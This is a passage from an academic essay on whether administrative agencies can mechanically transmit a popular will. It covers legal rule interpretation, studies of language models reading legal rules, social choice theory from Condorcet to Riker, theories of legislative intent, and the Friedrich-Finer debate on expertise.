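Many philosophers also reject Kripke's reading. Wittgenstein himself wrote that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this in how we follow it in actual cases. People who learned English together agree that a car is a vehicle. The argument against mechanical administration is compatible with this agreement, because it needs only the claim that shared practice sometimes leaves a case unsettled when an official still has to act. The guard's decision about the bicycle is one such case, and refuting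 Kripke would not settle it.

### Rules that bind even when they work badly

The obvious defense of the transmission-belt ideal is that most cases are clear. Hart himself insisted on this, and thought that seeing choices everywhere was as much a mistake as seeing none. The guard may turn away five hundred cars for every electric toy he has to make a decision about. If real choices are that rare, the ideal might be a good approximation even though it ignores them.

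How good the approximation is depends on which cases reach officials. Drivers who know about the ban stay away, so an unusual number of the people who come to the gate and argue will have cyclists' problems. The same probably holds for agencies, since people are more likely to dispute a decision they have some chance of overturning. One hard case can also matter more than thousands of easy ones. The EPA had to choose between 12 and 9 only once in that review, but the choice affected air across the whole country.

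The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer offered a better defense in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the diners. The ban keeps out a spaniel that would bother nobody and lets in a man who shouts into his phone. A waiter who judged whether each dog would annoy people would be applying the reason for the rule, not the rule itself. Schauer concluded that a rule affects decisions independently of its purpose only if people follow it in at least some cases where it serves that purpose badly.

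This means, contrary to Fuller, that the snoring traveler's case is clear. He is asleep in a railway station, and the law punishes that, even though fining him may be foolish. Schauer thought a legal system might sensibly tolerate some foolish results, because following the words of a rule makes officials more predictable and protects the public from officials with poor judgment. It also keeps power with the people who made the rule. Weber would have considered a guard a good official if he suspected the council would not mind the memorial but still refused to admit it, leaving the council to amend its own ordinance.

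This is probably as close as real administration can come to a transmission belt. But it doesn't help with the bicycle, where the meaning of the words is in doubt. Nor can an ordinance settle how strictly officials should read it, since they would have to interpret any clause about strictness too. Schauer accepted that a legal system has to choose how strictly to read its rules, and that even a strict system may let a rule give way in extreme cases, so somebody must still judge whether the man by the pond is one.

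### Language models as readers of rules

A human guard gets tired and may have a grudge against cyclists, whereas a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could read the ordinance in a second and never get bored. Kieffaber (2026) recalls that after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, people began to wonder whether everything was "just chess" with more squares and rules. In chess, the rules and the position settle which moves are legal. If law were like that, its apparent open texture might be a limitation of human readers, and a better reader would find the answers they miss.

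In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court decided an insurance dispute that depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and wrote in a separate opinion that such models might be useful because they are trained on a vast range of everyday writing.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 short insurance disputes that Brandon Waldon and other researchers had already put to more than 1,300 Americans. In one dispute, a car policy covers "accessories", and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. Purushothama and colleagues put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways, such as asking whether the customer was covered, whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed that he was covered. The facts and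 the policy stayed the same, so a reliable reader should have reached the same result all nine times.

That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plainest version of the question, which suggests that the facts made no difference to their answers. GPT-4 did best. On the plainest question, its output predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, after the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. Sometimes GPT-4's output was far from ordinary opinion. In one dispute, a sculptor's policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water, and her cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4's output strongly favored paying her, which only 17 percent of people supported.

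Other researchers had found the same weakness on fewer cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that the law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and found that models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Waldon and colleagues showed on two questions that small edits could easily change a model's judgment. A lawyer could therefore rephrase a question until the model gave the answer her client wanted.

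The models did badly, but these results are weak evidence about open texture. A model that changes its answer when someone inserts the word "not" has made a mistake, even though the insurance policy may have been clear. Some of the nine questions would confuse people too, such as the one asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the others were small or had little training beyond the basic stages.

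*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models disagree about whether a response complies with a rule. It uses 56 rules adapted from the written principles that the AI company Anthropic has used to train its Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them.

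In one of two remedies they tried, He and colleagues gave the models one of twelve strategies for reading rules, most of them adapted from the canons that courts use. The strategies generally reduced disagreement, but the effect varied by rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. This fits Hart's view that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty about a rule but not eliminate it.

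Their other remedy was to reword the rules. They had a single model judge each conversation twelve times, once under each strategy, and measured how much the verdicts varied. If *p* is the share of the twelve verdicts that find a response compliant, the disagreement is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of the twelve verdicts is 0 when all agree, 1 when they split six to six, and about 0.41 when one differs from the other eleven. It averaged 0.413 for a rule requiring responses to "minimize overall threats to humanity". After another model rewrote the rule to require responses to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033.

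The new wording is hardly more precise than the old, so the model's near-unanimity is hard to interpret. A more revealing revision replaced a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture with a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it plainly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Most of the people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, it seems to have made the rule clearer by settling an open question about what it required, as an agency does when it changes "work" to "any work at all". He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments do not necessarily match what the rulemaker intended.

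### Stricter than the judges

When researchers compare models with judges on whole cases, the models often look like Weber's ideal official. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. It simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges' decisions varied with sympathy for the defendant but not with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions varied with precedent but not with sympathy, as law students' decisions had. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed.

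They then tested newer models on an easier question. The judge had to decide which state's law applied to a hypothetical car accident. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Older or smaller models did worse, with 92 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79 for o4-mini and 50 for GPT-4.1.

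These scores are a good reason not to judge today's models by GPT-4's mistakes, though they concern a single kind of dispute. But a perfect score requires an answer key. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account, reports that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who ran the original experiment with the judges, assumed that South Dakota's standard required the law of the state where both parties lived. That reading is sensible, but competent judges can differ over a phrase like "most significant". GPT-5's answers therefore show that it can apply a clear rule like Wyoming's accurately, but under South Dakota's standard they show only that it agrees with Klerman and Spamann.

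*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed fair in the particular case, while the models mostly did not. Models told to follow the law gave little weight to justice, and models told to decide by justice gave little weight to the legal rules. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

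Depending on one line in its instructions, a model could follow Schauer and fine the traveler snoring in the railway station, or follow Fuller and let him go. That line is not in the law against sleeping in stations. Whoever writes it chooses between two theories of how officials should read the law, and so decides a great many cases at once.

The evidence is more mixed where a legal standard requires a judgment that no text spells out. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study in which the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and two computer scientists compared chatbots' judgments with people's about what a "reasonable person" would think or do. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

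### What consistency would prove

Suppose the town puts the same model at all ten gates of its park, and the model turns away every bicycle, however the cyclist phrases her request. A neighboring town with an identical ordinance buys a different model, which lets every bicycle in. Both systems are consistent, but the ordinance can't require both answers. If the word "vehicle" leaves open whether bicycles count, the ordinance requires neither answer, and each town has standardized a choice.

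A statute determines an answer only if any other answer would be a mistake. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a guard who admits a family car has made a mistake that any English speaker could point out to him, but a guard who admits a bicycle has not. Running one model a thousand times cannot show whether a case is like the car or the bicycle, just as asking one stubborn guard a thousand times could not.

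Agreement between different readers is better evidence, since every model and every passerby would be unlikely to call a car a vehicle for no good reason. But agreement can also mislead, because models that learn from much the same text could easily share a habit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if the five models in He's experiment had all agreed about "humanity's benefit", this might have been more troubling than their disagreement, because it would have created the illusion of a single correct reading. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, add that private interests shape the models, so a habit they share may not be one the public shares.

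Polling the public would not remove the problem. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful way to find a word's ordinary meaning might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers. If 55 of them thought a bicycle was a vehicle and 45 did not, a court could adopt the majority's view and get a definite answer by a method that looks democratic, but the split would show that English leaves the matter open.

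Standardizing a choice can still be very useful. Cyclists can plan their route if every gate treats them alike, and an injured worker's benefit should not depend on which examiner opens her file. Posner is more reluctant when the law does not settle a case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he said of close calls in an April 2026 lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can also argue with a machine's coin flip, provided they know it was one. Cyclists who are told that the software merely applied the town's ordinance may never think to ask the council for a different rule. If the town instead tells them that the ordinance left the question open and the software picked an answer, they can ask the council to vote on bicycles, which it has not yet done.

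## Is there a popular will to transmit?

The transmission-belt ideal assumes that the public has a will, which elections and legislative votes turn into instructions. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' opinions into decisions, gives reasons to doubt this even where the drafting is clear and the officials are obedient. If the cyclists persuade the council to vote on whether to allow bicycles, the guard will learn what most council members prefer. But most legislation involves more than two options, and a majority may then have no consistent preference.

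### Three blocs and three policies

Suppose a legislature of 99 members has to deal with soot from factories. It can set a strict limit, set a moderate limit, or pay factories a subsidy to install cleaner equipment. The members fall into three blocs of 33:

- Environmentalists want the strict limit most, then the moderate one. They like the subsidy least, because they think polluters should pay for their own equipment.
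- Business members want the moderate limit most, then the subsidy, and like the strict limit least.
- Members from factory towns want the subsidy most, because it protects jobs. They would take the strict limit over the moderate one, which they think would cost factories money without making anyone much healthier.

Every member has a clear and sensible ranking. But the strict limit beats the moderate limit, the moderate limit beats the subsidy, and the subsidy beats the strict limit, each by 66 votes to 33. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Whatever the legislature adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer one of the other options.

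The legislature still has to stop somewhere. Suppose it votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or moderate | Strict | Strict or subsidy | Subsidy |
| Moderate or subsidy | Moderate | Moderate or strict | Strict |
| Subsidy or strict | Subsidy | Subsidy or moderate | Moderate |

The option that enters last always wins. A chair who sets the order of votes can therefore get any of the three policies without changing anyone's mind. If the subsidy wins, the agency that pays it is carrying out a real majority vote. Under a different chair, though, the same members with the same opinions would have told it to enforce a strict limit.

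Members can respond by voting strategically. Under the first order, the environmentalists can see that the strict limit will win the first vote and then lose to the subsidy. If they vote for the moderate limit instead, it wins both votes and they avoid the result they like least. But an official who later read the record would see that environmentalists voted against a strict limit, and might wrongly conclude that they didn't want one.

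### What Arrow proved

Perhaps the legislature just needs a better way to combine its members' rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, asked whether any procedure could reliably turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. In 1951 he proved that none could, if it had to meet a few conditions that look quite modest. In the standard form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

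1. *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. *Social ordering.* It must always rank the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produce a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must put that option higher.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* There must be no single person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
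5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the soot example shows. Other methods fail other conditions. The Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking, fails the fifth. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, illustrates this with a reception where five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must all have the same drink. Each person ranks six drinks, and the last earns no points, the next one point, and so on up to five for the first. The business school ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Coffee wins by 40 points to 25.

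The organizer, who wants alcohol, now adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them below beer. Beer wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed how they rank beer against coffee.

Defenders of the Borda count reply that it uses information about how strongly people feel, which votes on pairs discard. But Dowding notes that the points depend as much on the length of the list as on anyone's feelings. In the beer example, the list changed while the theologians' objection stayed just as strong.

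Arrow's theorem is easy to overstate. It concerns what a procedure can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, so a procedure that breaks one of the conditions may still work well for the rankings people actually have. Many writers also think some of the conditions are too demanding.

### From any policy to any other

Lawmakers often have to settle several amounts at once, such as how strict to make a limit and how large to make a subsidy. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that whoever controls the agenda has far more power in such cases.

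Suppose both the limit and the subsidy run from 0 to 100. Of three legislators, Ames wants a limit of 40 and a subsidy of 40, Bell wants 60 and 40, and Cole wants 50 and 60. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to his favorite on a graph of the two policies. The chair starts with a limit of 50 and a subsidy of 40, then puts three new proposals to a vote, each against the winner of the previous vote. The table gives each legislator's distance from each policy the chair presents.

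| Limit, subsidy | Ames | Bell | Cole | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | (starting point) |
| 40, 45 | 5 | 20.6 | 18 | Ames and Cole |
| 60, 60 | 28.3 | 20 | 10 | Bell and Cole |
| 55, 25 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 35.4 | Ames and Bell |

Each change won a majority, yet all three legislators ended up further from what they wanted than when they started. McKelvey proved that when policy has two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the members' preferred policies balance in a rare way.

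The result assumes that the chair can make unlimited proposals and that members never look ahead. Real legislators would probably notice what was happening. Dowding cites David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks's view that theorems of this kind describe the formal properties of voting rules, not how people behave. McKelvey therefore showed that if legislatures are not chaotic, something other than majority preference must be holding policy in place, but he did not show that they are chaotic.

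### A majority for the reasons but against the result

Majorities can be inconsistent even when every question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose Ames, Bell and Cole agree that a strict limit on soot is justified if and only if present levels are dangerous and factories can afford to cut them. They vote on whether the levels are dangerous, whether factories can afford the cuts, and whether the limit is justified.

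| | Is the soot dangerous? | Can factories afford to cut it? | Should there be a strict limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bell | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each legislator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can also happen in courts. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post, describes three judges who must decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract.

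List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other procedures share this problem with majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent views its members hold, counts all members equally, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

A legislature can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the result, or by voting only on the result. It adopts the strict limit under the first method but not the second, so the policy depends on which method someone chooses.

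The dilemma is a problem for officials who follow Fuller's advice to consult a law's purpose. An agency that inferred the legislature's purpose from what most members believed about soot might conclude that the legislature favored a strict limit, even though most members had voted against one.

### Riker's conclusion

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that these results make the will of the people a meaningless idea. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he took populism to be the view that government policy ought to be the will of the people and that people are free when their wishes are law.

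Riker's first argument was that different reasonable procedures can turn the same preferences into different results, so no single result has a special claim to be what the people want. His second was that, even if everyone agreed on a procedure, strategic voting and agenda control would keep us from knowing whether the result reflected people's real preferences. He called election results "arbitrary" for these reasons. Dowding explains that Riker did not mean they were random.

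Riker still thought elections were worth having, because voters can use them to remove officials who are corrupt, oppressive or incompetent. Mackie, his best-known critic, objects that if results are arbitrary, an official may lose office no matter how well he behaves. Dowding answers that elections give officials a reason to behave well as long as bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones. This seems sufficient, since a penalty can deter people without being perfectly accurate.

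If Riker is right, the injured warehouse worker can still help vote out the legislators who wrote her disability statute. But neither she nor the agency can claim that the statute expresses what the public wanted to do about back injuries, and a president can't claim a national mandate for his regulations either.

Riker's second argument goes too far, however, because the fact that some votes are manipulated doesn't mean we can never trust one. Dowding compares Riker's reasoning to that of a husband who isn't sure what his wife just said and decides he can never know what she has said. Mackie adds that a chair can manipulate a vote only if he knows roughly what members want, so Riker cannot claim both that manipulation is everywhere and that preferences are unknowable. But an official who reads the record twenty years later may know much less about what members wanted than the chair did.

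### Congress as a "they"

In a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", Riker's student Kenneth Shepsle applied these doubts to the intentions that courts and agencies attribute to lawmakers. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* (Jorgensen and Shepsle 1994) gives the example of two factions that need each other's votes to pass a clean air bill. One insists on protecting the nation's air without exception, and the other on allowing some deterioration where the air is very clean. Each would rather have no bill than one with only the other side's wording.

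The factions might pass the bill with both provisions in it, knowing the two could conflict. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50, because each faction is betting that the courts will later favor its side. The factions could also leave the subject out of the bill. A court might then want to fill the gap with what Congress would have intended, but "the gap itself is the intent of the enacting coalition".

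An agency that reads the resulting statute may have to choose between the two provisions. It may have legal authority to choose, but it is not passing on an agreement, because the factions never reached one. No one can measure bureaucratic drift here either, because the lawmakers intended no single policy to compare with the agency's choice.

Large bills cause a similar problem even when no provisions conflict. Members vote on the whole package, and rarely on whether to remove a particular provision. Some may have accepted a provision they disliked to get one they wanted. A majority accepted the package, but we often don't know whether a majority wanted any particular part of it. Jorgensen and Shepsle conclude that stretching a provision to cover a new case is risky, because some members who accepted the provision reluctantly might have refused a broader one.

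*Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) shows that lawyers of very different schools share these doubts. In 1930 Max Radin thought there was almost no chance that several hundred legislators had all pictured the same situation when they passed a law. Justice Antonin Scalia believed that there was no legislative intent on 99.99 percent of the statutory disputes that reach the courts. Even Schuck, who defends broad delegation, counts talk of legislative intent among our "necessary fictions".

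Bressman and another law professor, Abbe Gluck, surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation. These staff considered committee reports at least as important as a bill's wording in shaping how legislators understood it. But legislators vote on the wording, not the reports. Manning argues that a survey cannot settle whether the wording or the reports count as Congress's decision, because that depends on what gives a legislature its authority. He seems right. Ronald Dworkin made a related point in 1986, when he asked whether the intentions behind a statute include those of members who voted against it or of the president who signed it.

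These arguments are strongest for a law's details and much weaker for its main purpose. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse rejects what she calls "cheap intent skepticism" and argues that groups like Congress act and make decisions. We can know that Congress decided to have the EPA set limits on air pollution without a theory of group minds.

### When opinions fall along a line

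In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose the legislature has to choose a soot limit of 8, 10 or 12, and each number is the favorite of 33 members. Those who want 8 prefer 10 to 12, and those who want 12 prefer 10 to 8. The limit of 10 therefore beats each of the others by 66 to 33, and it wins whatever order the chair chooses for the votes. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite beats every other option.

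Preferences over a strict limit, a moderate limit and a subsidy are not single-peaked here. If they were, the option in the middle of the line would be nobody's last choice, but each of these policies is the last choice of one bloc. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved a similar result for the discursive dilemma. Majority judgments are consistent if we can line the members up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes stands on one side and everyone who answers no on the other.

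Opinions often fall at least roughly along a single scale, because people in the same society tend to see a choice in similar terms. When the choice is a single number, such as the limit for fine particles, a majority may well have a stable preference. But that preference depends on which options are available. If someone also proposes a subsidy, there may no longer be a stable majority for any option.

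### Did the cycles happen?

Riker claimed that cycles and manipulation had shaped American history. One of his examples was a 1956 bill to help pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment denying the money to segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then voted down the amended bill. Riker thought the bill would have passed without the amendment. If so, majorities preferred the original bill to no bill, no bill to the amended bill, and the amended bill to the original.

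The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer that part of the cycle. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie re-examined this case and the others that Riker and his followers had used, including Lincoln's election. According to Dowding, critics say that Riker's school found only a dozen or so examples in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie argued that in each of them either the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it was extremely weak. He thinks politicians are generally too shrewd to be tricked by a clever agenda.

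Dowding considers this history the best part of Mackie's book but finds his theoretical arguments less convincing. In the review *Democracy Defended*, Hinich (2005) calls Mackie's interpretation of the theoretical work "excessively argumentative". A commentator on the economics website Econlib supports Mackie's general point by asking which important issues really cycle. It is hard to believe, for instance, that the minimum wage only seems popular.

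Mackie is more convincing than Riker about the history. Riker claimed that manipulation was everywhere, so he needed many good cases, and he had few. Cycles may be more common than the record suggests, because legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options, but this leaves their frequency uncertain rather than supporting Riker's claim. Many statutes therefore probably reflect what most legislators wanted on the main question. But Mackie's history provides little evidence about whether most legislators had any view on the questions those statutes left to agencies.

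### Rules that keep policy in place

In 1979 Shepsle offered another explanation of why legislatures are much more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. They divide subjects among committees and restrict the amendments that members can propose, which prevents most of the possible cycles.

Suppose Ames, Bell and Cole must vote on the limit and the subsidy separately. They want limits of 40, 60 and 50, so the middle position is 50. They want subsidies of 40, 40 and 60, so the middle position is 40. If they adopt a limit of 50 and a subsidy of 40, no majority will vote to change either number alone.

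The chair started from this same policy. His first step changed both numbers at once, to 40 and 45, which the rule forbids. Ames and Cole are a majority and would still prefer that change, but they can't propose it. The policy is stable because of the rule, and a different rule might have produced a different stable policy. Jorgensen and Shepsle therefore warn against treating such a result as the ideal policy of a single decision-maker.

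Riker replied that if the rules decide who wins, people who dislike the result will fight over the rules, and there may be no stable majority for those either. This happens less often than he feared, because members value settled rules for many other reasons. Adopting a rule before anyone knows which bills it will favor is also fairer than letting a chair pick the order of votes to suit himself. Procedure can therefore make a decision fair and lasting even if it cannot show that the public wanted it.

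### Authority without a shared preference

Some legal philosophers think a statute does not need a prior collective preference behind it. Jeremy Waldron agrees with the skeptics that a legislature is many people with very different states of mind. According to a review of Richard Ekins's 2012 book *The Nature of Legislative Intent* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Waldron defends a "voting machine" model, in which a statute is the output of a process rather than an agent's choice. He thinks people who disagree still need common rules, and that majority voting is a respectful way to make them because it gives everyone's view equal weight. He therefore thinks the winning text deserves obedience, even from those who voted against it.

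On this view, if the subsidy wins the last vote, the agency should pay it, even though 66 of the 99 members prefer the moderate limit. They can propose the moderate limit again, but the subsidy is the law until they enact it.

Ekins agrees with Waldron that nobody can add up the private intentions of hundreds of legislators, but he argues that members share an intention to legislate together by a set procedure. When a bill passes, the legislature as a whole adopts the bill's plan, and members who voted no still belong to the body that adopted it. On this view, readers can interpret a statute as one coherent scheme without knowing what any member privately thought.

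This is a plausible account of a well-organized legislature, but Manning notes that Ekins doubts how well Congress fits it. Congress's statutes are less likely to be coherent because so many of its members can block a bill. The clean air bill with two deliberately conflicting provisions is a particularly hard case for Ekins because it looks more like two plans than one.

In *Collective Mental Action*, Flanagan tries to keep the idea that a legislature can act without requiring it to be so coherent. He starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's suggestion that a statute expresses a collective intention because members accept a common procedure. Flanagan objects that a member who likes the existing law may have no reason to accept a procedure that lets others change it, so Bratman's account would in effect give that member a veto. Flanagan instead argues that members have a duty to take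 part because they are members, since the constitution gives the power to legislate to the whole body.

He also prefers to speak of a legislature's will rather than its intention. An intention is a plan that someone has to keep holding over time. An act of will can be complete once it is done, like forgiving someone. This would explain why a statute stays in force after an election replaces most of the members who passed it, and why a new majority can reverse it without any breakdown in the legislature's reasoning.

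Flanagan's version of the legislative will is much thinner than the popular will that Riker attacked. The vote creates this will, so it can't guide an official on a matter the vote did not settle. It also depends on rules that the US Constitution leaves largely unstated. Flanagan points out that the Constitution does not say who controls the voting agenda in either chamber. In a majority cycle, whoever controls the agenda may decide what the legislature's will is.

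### What an agency can still transmit

Defenders of the transmission-belt ideal can meet these objections by revising it so that an agency acts legitimately when it carries out what the legislature validly enacted, whether or not a popular will lay behind it. Cycles, package deals and the order of votes are then no objection, because the agency only has to carry out the statute, not find a preference that existed before it.

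The drawback of this procedural version is that an official can no longer tell the warehouse worker that the public wanted her claim refused. He can tell her that representatives she helped elect, each with an equal vote, passed the statute he applied. That is a decent reason for her to accept the decision, but it depends on the procedure having been fair, which is harder to claim if one powerful chair decided which options came to a vote.

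The procedural version also gives the official no help when the statute doesn't settle a question. Someone who believed in a popular will could fill the gap by asking what the people or their representatives would have wanted, and claim to be transmitting the answer. A defender of the procedural version can't do this, because on that view only what the legislature enacted has authority. Suppose all 99 members privately favored a soot limit of 10 but passed a statute that said only "protect public health". The agency might find their preference useful as advice, but the legislature would not have instructed it to adopt that limit.

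A defender might combine the two versions, following the text where it is clear and public opinion where it isn't. This could work reasonably well when opinions fall along a single scale, as they may for a soot limit. But the official would have to decide whose opinion counts and which options to ask about. In the soot example, adding or removing the subsidy as an option is enough to create or eliminate a majority cycle, so the official's choice of options might determine the result.

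## Expertise as a rival ground of legitimacy

An official who cannot find an answer in the statute or in public opinion can still ask what would work. An engineer choosing a lifting limit for warehouses may not know what Congress wanted but may know a great deal about back injuries. Under premise 1 of the transmission-belt ideal, her knowledge gives her no authority, because only a choice by the public's elected representatives can confer it. Several writers since the 1930s have rejected this premise. They think an agency can earn authority by knowing how to achieve public goals, much as a pilot has authority in the cockpit because she can fly the plane, although the passengers chose the destination.

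### Landis and government by specialists

James Landis gave this view its best-known statement in *The Administrative Process* (1938), based on lectures at Yale. He had recently chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market.

Landis observed that government had become responsible for the condition of whole industries, such as banking and railroads. He thought regulating an industry was much like running one. A regulator must know the details, adjust requirements as conditions change, and act fast in a crisis. Legislators can't easily do this because they move from subject to subject, and judges see only the disputes people bring them. Someone who works on one industry full-time for years can learn enough to do it well. Landis therefore wanted agencies to investigate, make rules and decide cases, as the managers of a company would, even though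 this combined powers that the Constitution separates. He applied the same test of expertise to judges, who he thought should settle questions of law because they know the law.

William O. Douglas, who succeeded Landis at the SEC, made a similar case in a 1938 talk, *Virtues of the Administrative Process*. He said that precise formulas for modern finance would be as hard to write as a definition of reasonable speed for a car under all conditions. The comparison supports Landis's argument less than Douglas supposed. Legislatures do set speed limits, and drivers tolerate a limit that is too low for an empty road because they at least know what it is.

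Landis's argument also needs a goal that people agree on. He more or less had one at the SEC, since hardly anyone defends stock fraud. Ritchie, in *Reforming the Regulatory Process*, attributes Landis's enthusiasm for expert commissions largely to his time there. Landis lost that enthusiasm after chairing the Civil Aeronautics Board and later representing a client before it. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes. An expert can forecast how many people will fly from Denver to Chicago, but it is much less clear how expertise could help the board choose which airline should get the route.

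As the public lost faith in experts, a decline Stewart described, judges drew a different lesson from their own lack of expertise. Martin Shapiro, in *On Predicting the Future of Administrative Law*, recalls that in the 1940s judges deferred to agencies because judges were not experts. By the 1960s many Americans thought that experts had taken sides in politics, and lack of expertise became a reason to trust judges to supervise the agencies.

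### Friedrich against Finer

Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, asked what makes an official responsible when nobody can supervise most of what he does. His argument in *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility* (1940) runs roughly as follows:

1. Policy goes on taking shape while officials carry it out, so officials help to make it.
2. Elected bodies cannot control this work effectively.
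3. Much of the work is technical, and only other specialists can tell whether an official has done it well.
4. An official can sense what the public wants without waiting for an order.
5. An official therefore acts responsibly if he meets the standards of his profession and responds to public sentiment.

Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied to Friedrich in 1941. He thought that officials' part in making policy was a reason to control them more closely, though he did not deny that they need some latitude. Friedrich had begun his discussion of premise 2 with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which the British government let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, Finer took this as an attempt to show that responsibility to Parliament does not work, and he thought that where control was weak, it should be strengthened.

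Finer argued against premise 3 by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. An official may be answerable to someone who can correct or punish him, or he may simply feel a duty to do his job well. Professional standards can supply the feeling of duty, but Finer thought officials sooner or later abuse their power if nobody outside can punish them, and that an official's conscience may help him justify the abuse. On premise 4, he held that officials work for what the public wants, not what they themselves think it needs, and that those wants bind officials only when they come through an elected body. He concluded that elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as is technically feasible.

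*Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate* (Jackson, 2009) treats the dispute as one between the two ideas in its title, which helps explain why each man is convincing where the other is weak. Finer is right that a profession's approval is not the public's approval. An engineer could satisfy every colleague with a lifting limit that most voters would think absurdly strict. But Friedrich is right about the examiner who assesses the injured warehouse worker. No committee of Congress will read her file, so whether the examiner reads it carefully depends mostly on his training, colleagues and own standards.

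Finer also makes a large concession in his conclusion, because how much detail is "technically feasible" depends on how much legislators know. In 1941 they knew far less than the agencies did. If they could know as much, Finer's principle would leave officials much less to decide.

### Deliberation and the civil service's own principles

In *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), the law professor Seidenfeld agreed that the New Deal's defense had failed, and observed that most agency decisions did not follow from uncontroversial expert evaluation. But he thought expertise could still support a better argument. According to civic republicanism, a political theory, government decisions should come out of public deliberation that takes everyone's values seriously and in which people may change their minds, and should not simply divide benefits among interest groups.

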